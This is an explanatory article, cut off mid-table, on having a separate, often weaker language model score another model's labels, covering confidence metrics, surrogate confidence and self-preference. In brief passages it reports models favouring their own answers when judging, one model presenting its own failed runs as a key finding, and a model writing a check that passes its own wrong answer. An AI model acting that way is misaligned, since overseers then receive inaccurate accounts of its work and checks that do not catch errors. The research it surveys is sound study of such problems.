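# Scoring a stronger model's labels with a separate, weaker verifier model

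## How one model scores another model's labels

People who need large labeled datasets often have a language model do the labeling, and then need a way to find its mistakes. One way is to have a second model check the labels. The first model, the labeler, assigns a label to an item or answers a question. The second, the verifier, gives that label a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the label is more likely to be correct. Whoever runs the system uses the scores to decide which labels to keep and which to discard or pass to a person. The verifier is often weaker than the labeler. Most measurements of how well weaker verifiers score labels used models from 2023 to 2025.

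### One label from start to finish

Refuel, a company that makes data-labeling software, introduces its open-source labeling library, Autolabel, with an example that sorts film reviews into positive, negative and neutral. One of the reviews reads, "A rare exception to the rule that great literature makes disappointing films." The labeler, GPT-3.5 Turbo, receives the instructions, three sample reviews with their labels, and then this review, and it returns a one-word label.

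Suppose the word is "negative". The reviewer is praising the film, so the label is wrong, but it is an easy mistake to make with "disappointing" so near the end. The label alone shows no sign of doubt. The verifier receives the review and the label and returns a score, say 0.20. The operator has set a threshold of 0.8, so the label stays out of the dataset and goes to a person, who changes it to "positive". If the score had been 0.92, the wrong label would have entered the dataset, and probably nobody would have looked at it again. A threshold of 0.8 is realistic, since an example in Refuel's *Python SDK*, a guide to the company's later commercial product, filters for labels with confidence of at least 0.8.

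Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) formalize the same pipeline in *ACT as Human*. A labeler f gives each item x a label ŷ = f(x). The true label y is unknown. A second model g reads the item and the label and returns g(x, ŷ), an estimate of P(y ≠ ŷ | x), the probability that the label is wrong. Subtracting this estimate from 1 gives a confidence score. If the budget covers B human reviews in a dataset of N items, the operator sets the threshold on g high enough that at most B items reach it. People relabel those items, and the other items keep their machine labels.

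Lin and colleagues treat the human's label as the truth, a convenient simplification that most work of this kind makes. In Refuel's *Benchmarks*, skilled human annotators agreed with the reference labels 86% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed 88.4% of the time. A single reviewer is therefore wrong about one time in seven on those datasets, and presumably more often on the hard items that get low scores.

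Systems differ in what the verifier is given and what it outputs. In work for the CHI 2024 conference, Megagon Labs had the labeler write an explanation with each label and trained a verifier to assess both, and people then redid the labels with the lowest scores. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), a study of tutoring dialogue, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini checked one another's labels in all six pairings, and each model also checked its own, which is self-verification. The verifier read the rubric, the tutor's words and the labeler's rationale, and answered "retain" or "revise". Because this is in effect a score with only two values, the operator has no threshold to adjust afterwards.

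Sometimes the second model never sees the label. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) took the answer from GPT-4 and the confidence from Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had answered the same question independently. This method is called surrogate confidence. If GPT-4 answers B and Llama 2 assigns a probability of 0.9 to C, GPT-4's B still receives a score of 0.9. The score can be informative only if questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

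### Where the practice came from

Autolabel computed its scores from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o mini sorts news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model gave "Art" a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. Programmers usually see these probabilities as logarithms, called "logprobs". The logprob for "Art" was about −0.028.

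A token probability measures how strongly the model favors a word, not how often the model is right. In an OpenAI example, GPT-4o was asked whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace had enough information to answer two questions that the article only partly covered. It answered "False" for one and "True" for the other, both with a probability above 99%.

In 2023, most of the models that people wanted to use as labelers did not return token probabilities. Refuel's documentation for Autolabel said that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was the only supported model that did. For every other model, Refuel ran its own model as a hosted service. Autolabel sent the service the input and the finished label, and the service computed the label's probability under Refuel's model. In the documentation's example, Anthropic's claude-v1 picks out the names of people, places and organizations in a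 text, and the setting "compute_confidence" has Refuel's model score the result.

In *Improving data quality with confidence*, a July 2023 post on Refuel's blog, Bansal and Desai called this other model a "Verifier LLM". According to *LLM*, personal notes by ocholuo that appear to copy much of the post, GPT-4 wrote the labels and FLAN-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, scored them. If the notes are accurate, Refuel would have preferred GPT-4 in both roles and used FLAN-T5-XXL only because it couldn't get GPT-4's token probabilities, not because it expected a different model to judge better.

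By December 2023, OpenAI's chat models could return token probabilities, and a guide OpenAI published that month shows how to request them. A later version of the source code for Refuel's Autolabel requests these probabilities, but it marks Anthropic's models as not returning any.

### Three meanings of "weaker"

A verifier may be called weaker because it is less accurate than the labeler at the task, has fewer parameters, or costs less to run. Studies mix these meanings. Shrivastava and colleagues call their surrogate models both weaker and smaller, and argue that using a small model keeps their method cheap. The distinction hardly matters for some pairs, such as Llama 2 13B and GPT-4. Llama 2 13B, the smallest model they tried, answered an average of 47.2% of questions correctly across twelve datasets, compared with 73.5% for GPT-4.

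They also used text-davinci-003 as a surrogate. It answered 57.1% of questions correctly, compared with 58.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it was slightly less accurate than the model whose labels it would verify. But Autolabel's code lists text-davinci-003 at $0.02 per thousand input tokens and GPT-3.5 Turbo at $0.0015, so the verifier would have cost about thirteen times as much per input token as the labeler.

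A less accurate verifier does not have to be small. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o as the labeler in their verifier experiments, and the open models they tried as verifiers all had more than 70 billion parameters, because they expected larger models to be better critics. One of these, LLaVA-OneVision 72B, did poorly when it labeled everyday photographs and pictures of clothing itself. But it was the most accurate of the six models tested on a set of questions about medical scans, ahead of GPT-4o, so which model is weaker depends on the dataset.

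A verifier is best called "weaker" only when it is less accurate than the model whose labels it scores. Lower accuracy makes the arrangement puzzling, because a model that gets more items wrong has to spot the errors of one that gets fewer wrong. A verifier that is just small or cheap can be called that instead.

### Measuring a verifier on ten labels

The table holds ten invented labels, in order of the verifier's score. Label J is the misread film review.

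| Label | Verifier's score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | yes |
| B | 0.95 | yes |
| C | 0.92 | no |
| D | 0.90 | yes |
| E | 0.85 | yes |
| F | 0.70 | yes |
| G | 0.60 | yes |
| H | 0.55 | no |
| I | 0.35 | yes |
| J | 0.20 | no |

The base rate is the share of labels that are correct before any checking, here 7 in 10. With a threshold of 0.8, the operator keeps five of the ten labels, A to E, so coverage, the share of labels kept, is 50%. Four of those five are correct, so accuracy among the accepted labels is 80%. The verifier gain, the improvement over the base rate, is 10 percentage points.

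The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct labels that the verifier accepts, here 4 of 7, or 57%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong labels that it rejects, here 2 of 3, or 67%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, the verifier also accepts F, G and H. TPR then rises to 86% and coverage to 80%, while TNR falls to 33% and accuracy among the accepted labels to 75%.

These quantities fit together in one formula. With b for the base rate,

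accuracy of accepted labels = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR)).

At the 0.8 threshold this gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), the same 80%. If the verifier's TPR and TNR stay the same but the labeler is right 95% of the time, accuracy among accepted labels is 97%, a gain of only 2 points. Of every 100 labels, about 44 would go to review, and about 41 of those would be correct. The verifier still catches the same share of errors, but there are far fewer errors to catch and many more correct labels to hold up. An operator therefore learns rather little from a TPR or TNR without the base rate.

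AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well the scores rank correct labels above wrong ones, without fixing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against the share of wrong labels accepted at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has 7 correct labels and 3 wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. Two correct labels outscore C, six outscore H and all seven outscore J, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

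Some papers use "AUC" for a measure other than AUROC. Shrivastava and colleagues use it for the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. They compute accuracy on the single top-scored label, on the top two, and so on, then average over all levels of coverage. For the ten labels this gives 0.81, while random scores would get 0.70, the fraction of the labels that are correct. A more accurate labeler therefore raises the AUC even if the verifier is no better. When GPT-4 stated its own confidence in words, Shrivastava and colleagues measured an AUC of 80.5% but an AUROC of only about 65% on the same answers. Mistaking the first figure for an AUROC would greatly overstate how well those scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

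A verifier's scores are calibrated if they match how often the labels are correct. For example, about 80% of the labels scored 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups labels into bins by score, finds the absolute difference between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of labels in each bin. If labels A to E are in one bin and F to J are in another, the first bin has an average score of 0.92 and is 80% correct, while the second has an average score of 0.48 and is 60% correct. Both differences are 0.12, so the ECE is 0.12. ECE depends on the choice of bins, since putting all ten labels in a single bin gives an average score of 0.70, a share correct of 0.70, and an ECE of 0.

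The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the verifier's score for each label and the outcome, which is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better. The ten labels have a Brier score of 0.19, and almost half of that comes from label C, a wrong label that the verifier scored at 0.92.

A verifier that returned 0.70 for every label would be perfectly calibrated here, with an ECE of zero, because exactly 70% of the labels are correct. It would also be useless, because every pair would be tied, giving an AUROC of 0.5, and any threshold would accept all ten labels or reject all ten. Shrivastava and colleagues cite this degenerate case as a reason to concentrate on AUC and AUROC. The constant verifier's Brier score is only slightly worse than the original verifier's (0.21 versus 0.19), even though only the original's scores carry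 any information about which labels are correct.

Scores can also be poorly calibrated without ranking the labels any worse. Halving every score in the table keeps the order the same, so AUROC remains 0.71, but the average score drops to 0.35 for labels that are right 70% of the time. Autolabel's own scores may not even be on a probability scale. In an example in its documentation, Refuel sets the threshold at about 2.207, which is too high to be a probability but can still separate better labels from worse ones.

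## Why use a separate model as the checker

Refuel added a second model in 2023 because it could not get token probabilities from the first. That reason applies only while the provider withholds them. Other reasons for separating labeling from checking don't depend on a provider's policy, but the evidence for them is uneven. One popular argument is that checking an answer is easier than finding it, but this is much more applicable to Sudoku than to labeling.

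### Access to token probabilities

Anyone running an open-weight model can read every token probability, but the provider of a closed model decides whether to expose them. Providers can set different policies for different models and change them over time, as OpenAI did in 2023. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) obtained token probabilities through OpenAI's API for tests on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are several years old, and their token probabilities being available doesn't guarantee the same for GPT-6.2 Astra or any other current model. An operator needs to check that the exact model exposes token probabilities before building a pipeline that depends on them.

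Open models are the safe choice for access, but they are currently clearly weaker than the best closed models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on the index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its developer had not yet released the weights. It scored 46, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. A team that picks its verifier for access will therefore probably get one that is weaker than its labeler, and access alone is no reason to expect the verifier's scores to be good.

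### Doubts that models do not report

Without token probabilities, the operator can still prompt the labeler for a confidence score, but these scores are of little use if GPT-4 is typical. GPT-4's stated confidences clustered on a few high values, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that they only weakly predicted which answers were correct.

Models newer than GPT-4 also have trouble recognizing what they don't know. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and also measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%, both at maximum effort. If Astra answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline about 16. Astra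 ranks second among all models for accuracy on this test, so a model can know a great deal and still be bad at recognizing what it doesn't know.

The 59% measures how often the model answered, which is not quite the same as how confident it was. A model that guessed might still have reported low confidence if asked. The figure also isn't directly comparable with those from before October 2026, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

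The figure is still a concern for label checking. Labeling prompts usually require one of a fixed set of categories, so the labeler guesses whenever it doesn't know, and the operator can't rely on it to flag the guesses. But a second model may have the same weakness. Sol, an obvious cheap verifier for Astra's labels, guesses almost as often as Astra does. A separate verifier helps here only if a model judges another model's answers better than its own.

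### Preference for its own answers

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 to choose the better of two news summaries, one of which was the model's own. If two models compare their summaries without favoring their own, the probabilities they assign to their own summaries should add up to about 1. For example, if GPT-4 assigns 0.7 to its own summaries, GPT-3.5 should assign about 0.3 to its own. The sum was greater than 1 for every pair of models.

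GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognized their own text, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. This correlation is consistent with models favoring text because they recognize it, but doesn't prove it. The measurements were also noisy. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the two summaries swapped places, so its choices depended mostly on their order.

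A model that favors its own summaries may be right that they are better, and summaries have no answer key to check this against. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore tested self-preference on math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where a program can check which answers are correct. Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The stronger models favored their own answers more, but those preferences were mostly correct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one about 97% of the time.

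When its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it over a correct one 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These figures matter most for label checking because the verifier is meant to catch wrong labels. Chen and colleagues found that the bias shrank when models reasoned step by step before giving a verdict.

Their results are also an argument against weak verifiers. Models that solved more problems were better judges of other answers, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task. An operator who avoids self-preference by not using the strongest model as verifier loses some of that skill.

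Roytburg and colleagues asked whether a judge's apparent self-preference has much to do with authorship. A model that got a problem wrong probably finds it hard, and as a judge it may vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. So they replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much less the judge favored it. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B put an average probability of 54% on its own wrong answers, 20 points more than on other models' wrong answers. Neither number is precise, because it had made only 20 errors. Llama 3.1 8B put 33% on its own wrong answers, slightly less than on other models'. Across repeats of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than those of other models.

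The case for a separate verifier is weaker if a model passes its own wrong answers mainly because the questions are too hard for it. Another model of similar ability will then pass them too, unless it finds different questions hard.

Some real preference seems to remain, particularly in the larger Qwen models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) also found it in models much closer to the current frontier, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practicing doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did, and all eight models showed the effect. Revealing who wrote each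 answer made the bias slightly smaller.

This comparison holds the answer fixed, so differences in quality can't explain the gap. The gap might arise because the model has the same beliefs when it answers and when it ranks. A model that treats a certain drug as the right first choice will recommend it in its answer and then agree with that recommendation when it ranks. The model isn't favoring the answer because it wrote it, but if the belief is wrong, the error still gets past the check.

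Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Switching to another model from the same developer may not remove the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) covers models that take images as well as text. When one Qwen-based model judged the output of another, it showed a preference for that model in nine of 12 pairings.

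### Mistakes that carry over into the checks

A model can repeat a mistake when it checks its own work, even if it has no preference for that work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried out models on tasks from its own work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A check based on the same misunderstanding would presumably have passed the result.

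The same thing can happen when the check is code. Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. It answers 53 by adding 33 and 20, but this counts the six multiples of 15 twice. It then writes a test that compares 53 with the sum of 33 and 20, so the test passes. A program that checked each of the hundred numbers would have counted 47.

*Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* (Alwani and Wang, 2026) measured the false acceptance rate when one model writes both the solution and the assertions that check it. The rate on MATH-500 was 13.8% overall, 1.4% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, and 30.8% on the hardest. If it is the share of wrong solutions that were accepted, as is usual, TNR fell from about 99% on the easiest level to 69% on the hardest. Self-checking was therefore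 least reliable on the hardest problems, where a labeler tends to make the most errors.

The proposed alternative is a verifier from a different model family that never sees the solution. It reads the problem and writes a small program to test a proposed answer. Several models write such programs, and in the strict version the system accepts an answer only if the programs agree. On 498 of the MATH-500 problems, it accepted 171 answers (34%), all of them correct. On recent competition problems, which the labeler could not have seen in training, the accepted answers were still correct, but the share accepted fell to between 3% and 12%, which would leave nearly all of the problems to people.

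It is hard to say how much of this success comes from using a different model, because the verifier also works from the problem alone, runs code, and requires agreement. In the example with multiples of 3 and 5, the labeler itself might have written a sound test if it had started afresh from the question. An operator can try a fresh start with the labeler at little cost before paying for a second model.

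Alwani and Wang also give a reason to distrust agreement between models on old benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce 54.6% of MATH-500 word for word. Two models that have both memorized an answer will agree on it, so their agreement doesn't show how they would do on new data.

### Cost, and whether checking is easier than solving

A verifier can be much cheaper to run than the labeler because it can be a smaller model and its output is short. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Suppose each item is 1,000 tokens long and Astra writes 500 tokens to explain and state its label. Labeling 100,000 items would then cost $2,800. If Sol reads each item with Astra's 500 tokens and returns a score in about 10 tokens, checking the labels adds $310. The same checks would cost $1,240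 with Astra.

Those savings depend on short output. If Sol writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each score, the checks cost $2,300, almost as much as the labels. Sol is a convenient choice, but it belongs to the same model family as Astra, so its scores may be biased.

A cheap model is only useful as a checker if it can do the job. The usual argument that it can comes from the theory of computation, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Solving a hard Sudoku may take a long search with many false starts, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the printed clues are still in place. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, however hard they are to find, belong to a class called NP. If labels were as easy to check as Sudoku grids, a weak model could reliably check a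 strong model's labels.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether a June 2023 version of GPT-4 could improve its solutions by criticizing them and trying again. They used planning problems, an arithmetic game and graph coloring, a puzzle in which no two connected points may have the same color. Checking a coloring takes a single pass over the connections. In most of the tests, GPT-4's self-criticism made its results worse because it rejected too many valid solutions. When an ordinary program did the checking instead, results improved substantially. Most of the improvement remained even when GPT-4 got no feedback and kept answering the same prompt until the program accepted a solution.

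So checking was easy for the program but not for GPT-4. Stechly and colleagues argue that, to the extent that a language model answers by approximate retrieval of things it has seen, a problem's theoretical difficulty should hardly affect how well it does. Current models reason far better than that version of GPT-4, so the size of its failure is out of date, but the objection still stands. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares solving and verifying on the same tasks across several model families. It finds that models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving, in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems.

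In the newer work, models tended to make the opposite kind of error from GPT-4. They were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones (TPR was higher than TNR), and they tended to miss a small error in an otherwise correct solution. This pattern is bad for a verifier meant to keep wrong labels out of a dataset.

It is strange in one respect that a model can verify answers less accurately than it solves problems, because it could verify an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing. Such a model apparently either doesn't do this or is misled by the proposed answer. Surrogate confidence avoids the second problem because the surrogate model never sees the labeler's answer. But solving every problem again takes as much work as solving it the first time, so any saving must come entirely from the surrogate model's lower price.

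Most labels, unlike completed Sudoku grids, are no quicker to check than to produce. To check the label "negative" on a film review, the verifier has to read the review and decide what the reviewer thought, just as the labeler did. The Sudoku argument applies better when a task has explicit rules, for example that a date must appear in the document or that a total must match the items above it. Consistent with this, *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models verified more accurately when they had a rubric with explicit criteria.

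### A second model is not automatically independent

A separate verifier can even make the results worse. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) used 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. GPT-5.4 mini found a correct answer at least once in eight attempts on 54.7% of the problems, but when it had to choose among its own attempts, it picked a correct one on only 41.9%. A stronger verifier from another family improved on a model's own choices by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one made them 2.3 points worse. These differences amount to only three problems and two problems, so they are weak evidence. Still, the weaker verifier did not improve the selection, even though it had not produced the answers itself.

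A verifier from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the labeler. Models from rival companies learn from much of the same public text, so both may mislabel a review as "negative" because the word "disappointing" appears near the end. Suppose 10 of every 100 labels are wrong, and the verifier accepts 20% of wrong labels when its errors are unrelated to the labeler's. It then accepts two of the ten. If it instead shares the labeler's mistake on five of them, it accepts all five and one of the rest, for a total of six. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that verification helps less as the two models become more similar.

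## Scores read from the verifier's token probabilities

An operator who can read a verifier's token probabilities can score labels without training anything. Four such scores are in common use. Some of them depend little or not at all on what the labeler wrote, so the four can differ sharply on the same label.

### Four scores for one label

In the earlier example of the misread film review, the labeler wrote "negative" but the right label is "positive". Suppose a verifier is prompted to label the review, and its next-token probabilities are 0.70 for "positive", 0.25 for "negative" and 0.05 for "neutral".

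Surrogate confidence is the probability of the verifier's own favorite label. With x for the item, p_v for the verifier's probabilities and k running through the permitted labels,

surrogate confidence = max over k of p_v(k | x).

Here it is 0.70, and it would be 0.70 whatever the labeler had written. It measures how easy the item is for the verifier.

The label probability is p_v(ŷ | x), the verifier's probability for the label ŷ that the labeler chose. It is 0.25 for "negative" and would have been 0.70 for "positive". If the label has several tokens, the operator appends it to the prompt, runs the verifier over the whole text once, and looks up the probability of each label token. The verifier generates nothing, so this single pass takes much less compute than having it write an answer of more than a few tokens.

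Entropy measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability at a position:

H = −Σ p_v(w) ln p_v(w), summed over every token w in the vocabulary.

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 1.10 when three tokens have a third each. For the film review it is 0.75. Low entropy counts as high confidence. For longer labels, the operator averages the entropy over the positions. The entropy at a position depends on the tokens before it but not on the token the labeler put there, so for a one-token label, entropy, like surrogate confidence, is the same whichever label the labeler chose.

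The fourth score comes from asking. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered it the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability of "True". They had each model judge its own answers, but the same prompt works on another model's label. The safest version divides by the probability of both options:

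P(True) = p_v("True") / (p_v("True") + p_v("False")).

The table gives all four scores for the film review, with invented values for the last one.

| Score | What the verifier reads | Labeler wrote "negative" (wrong) | Labeler wrote "positive" (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate confidence | the review | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Label probability | the review and the label | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Entropy (lower is better) | the review and the label | 0.75 | 0.75 |
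| P(True) | the review, the label and a question about it | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Label probability looks like the better score in this example because the verifier happens to be right. When a weak verifier disagrees with a strong labeler, the verifier is usually wrong. Surrogate confidence ignores the disagreement and uses the verifier only to estimate how hard the item is.

### How length and wording distort the score

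Suppose the label has two tokens, and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The probability of the whole label is the product, 0.18. Products shrink with every added token, so many systems use the geometric mean instead, or its reciprocal, the perplexity. For a label of T tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_T,

geometric mean = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T)^(1/T)

perplexity = 1 / geometric mean = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p_t).

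The geometric mean is √0.18, or 0.42, and the perplexity is 2.36, so the verifier was about as uncertain, per token, as if it were choosing among 2.36 equally likely tokens. Ranking labels from highest to lowest geometric mean gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest perplexity. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) points out that the geometric mean is easier to interpret because it stays between 0 and 1, while perplexity has no upper limit.

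A one-token label with a probability of 0.40 scores far better than this two-token label by the product (0.40 against 0.18) but slightly worse by the geometric mean (0.40 against 0.42). Neither ranking is obviously right. The product falls as labels get longer, so a 20-token label with a probability of 0.95 on every token scores only 0.36. The geometric mean can hide an error. A ten-token label with nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.01 has a geometric mean of 0.63, well above the two-token label's 0.42. This is a problem if the label is a sentence and the improbable token is a wrong date.

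Research on models' uncertainty about their own output has run into the same problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalized ones for long answers, although in its tests on short answers about images the choice changed AUROC by no more than about 0.01. *TokUR* (2025) found that normalizing by length lowered AUROC on three sets of math problems. Scoring solutions by length alone, with longer ones counted as less trustworthy, performed competitively on those problems, presumably because models write more when a problem is hard for them. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that normalization can replace the old bias with a new one. An operator with a few hundred labels of known quality would do better to test both versions than to trust a general rule.

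The labeler's choice of words can also change the score. In an example from *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025), a model gives a probability of 0.8 to "vatican". That is the probability that the answer starts with "vatican", so it includes the answer "vatican city". To get the probability of "vatican" as a complete answer, the operator has to multiply by the probability that the text ends there. Suppose the verifier gives 0.7 to "city" as the next word and 0.3 to the end of the answer. Then "vatican city" scores 0.56 and "vatican" scores 0.24, although both are correct and mean the same thing.

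Labeling with a fixed set of categories avoids most of this. The operator can use single letters as labels, or compute the probability of every permitted label and divide each by the total. Software that reads only the first token still can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative", since both start with "very". *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less visible case. In the paper's prompt, the options 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 all started with the same token for Phi-3-mini, a small open model, so the first-token score could not tell them apart.

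### Llama 2's confidence and GPT-4's answers

Surrogate confidence became known through a 2023 experiment by Shrivastava and colleagues. They took up to 250 questions from each of twelve multiple-choice datasets: eight MMLU subjects, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA (science) and MedQA (medical licensing exams). GPT-4 answered each question and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. The surrogate, Llama 2 70B, was weaker, with an average accuracy of 58.8% against GPT-4's 73.5%.

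| Score for GPT-4's answers | Area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUC) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B's confidence | 82.1% | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence, with Llama 2 as tiebreaker | 83.0% | 0.69 |
| Best mixture of the two | 83.4% | 0.70 |

The AUC column makes the method look better than it is, because random scores would have given an AUC of 73.5%. AUROC barely changed when Llama 2's confidence replaced GPT-4's, and even a mixture of the two reached only 0.70.

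Results also vary widely between datasets. Switching to Llama 2's confidence raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.65 on conceptual physics, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.62 on business ethics and from about 0.67 to below 0.55 on TruthfulQA. Some of this variation is noise, since each dataset has so few questions, but an operator with a single task shouldn't expect to get the average result.

Llama 2's probabilities helped more when the labeler's stated confidences were worse. GPT-3.5's stated confidences were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51, and Llama 2's probabilities raised that to 0.71. In this pairing, though, the verifier was about as accurate as the labeler.

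GPT-4's stated confidences were weak mainly because they took so few distinct values. Across all twelve datasets it used only eight, compared with 1,456 for Llama 2 70B's probabilities, and it stated 0.9 on half of the questions. If correct and wrong answers were equally likely to get 0.9, a quarter of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer were tied at that value. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that round numbers like 90% are more common in the text that models learn from. They tried 24 prompts, and the results hardly changed. Telling the model that it was fine to be less sure, or sampling its output more randomly, made its answers less accurate and did not improve the AUC.

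The ties explain why mixing works. The mixture is

score = (1 − α) × stated confidence + α × surrogate confidence,

and the best α for GPT-4 was 0.4. Setting α to just 0.001 achieved 86% of the gain in AUC. Suppose GPT-4 states 0.9 for two answers, and Llama 2's confidence is 0.95 on one question and 0.40 on the other. With α at 0.001 the scores become 0.90005 and 0.89950. The second model has changed almost nothing except the order within the tie. This also answers a possible objection, that Shrivastava and colleagues found α by trying many values and keeping the best. That could have inflated the result a little, but most of the gain did not depend on the choice.

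Surrogate confidence depends on the two models finding the same questions hard. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that they generally do, and that a weaker model can detect that a question is hard even when it can't answer it. They found a correlation of 0.39 between which questions GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B got right, and 0.19 for GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, a worse surrogate. At the models' average accuracies, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that GPT-4 was right on about 88% of the questions the 70B model got right and about 53% of those it got wrong. For the 13B model, the figures would be about 82% and 66%. The operator knows only how confident the surrogate was, not which questions it got right, so some of this information is lost.

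The 13B model's scores, when mixed with GPT-4's stated confidence, still gave 66% of the AUC gain that the 70B model's scores gave.

Llama 2's probabilities were poorly calibrated as scores for GPT-4, with an expected calibration error of 0.242, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4's stated confidence and 0.123 for the mixture. This is expected because a probability that fits Llama 2's own accuracy will be too low for a model that is right much more often. Recalibration can correct this without changing the ranking.

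### The probability of the labeler's answer

Scoring the label's own tokens with a second model is older than surrogate confidence. Manakul, Liusie and Gales tried it in *SelfCheckGPT* (March 2023) on biographical passages written by GPT-3. Token probabilities from Meta's first open LLaMA model were noticeably worse than GPT-3's own at finding false sentences. LLaMA's entropy did better than its probabilities.

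The hosted service that Refuel ran for Autolabel worked the same way. Refuel's documentation gives results for 100 texts in which a model had marked the names of people, places and organizations. Keeping only the labels above a score threshold raised F1, which counts both missed and false names against the model, from 0.885 to 0.95, but reduced the share of texts with an accepted label from 98% to 79%. The sample is small, and it came from the company selling the service.

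*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) reports the most systematic test. Gorbett and Jana used seven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral and OLMo 3 families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. One model, the labeler, answered, and another, the verifier, read the answer in a single pass. They call the verifier's perplexity on the answer "cross-model perplexity" and its average entropy "cross-model entropy". They compared both with the labeler's entropy on its own answer. The table shows the mean AUROC over 14 or 15 pairs of models.

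| Benchmark | Labeler's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
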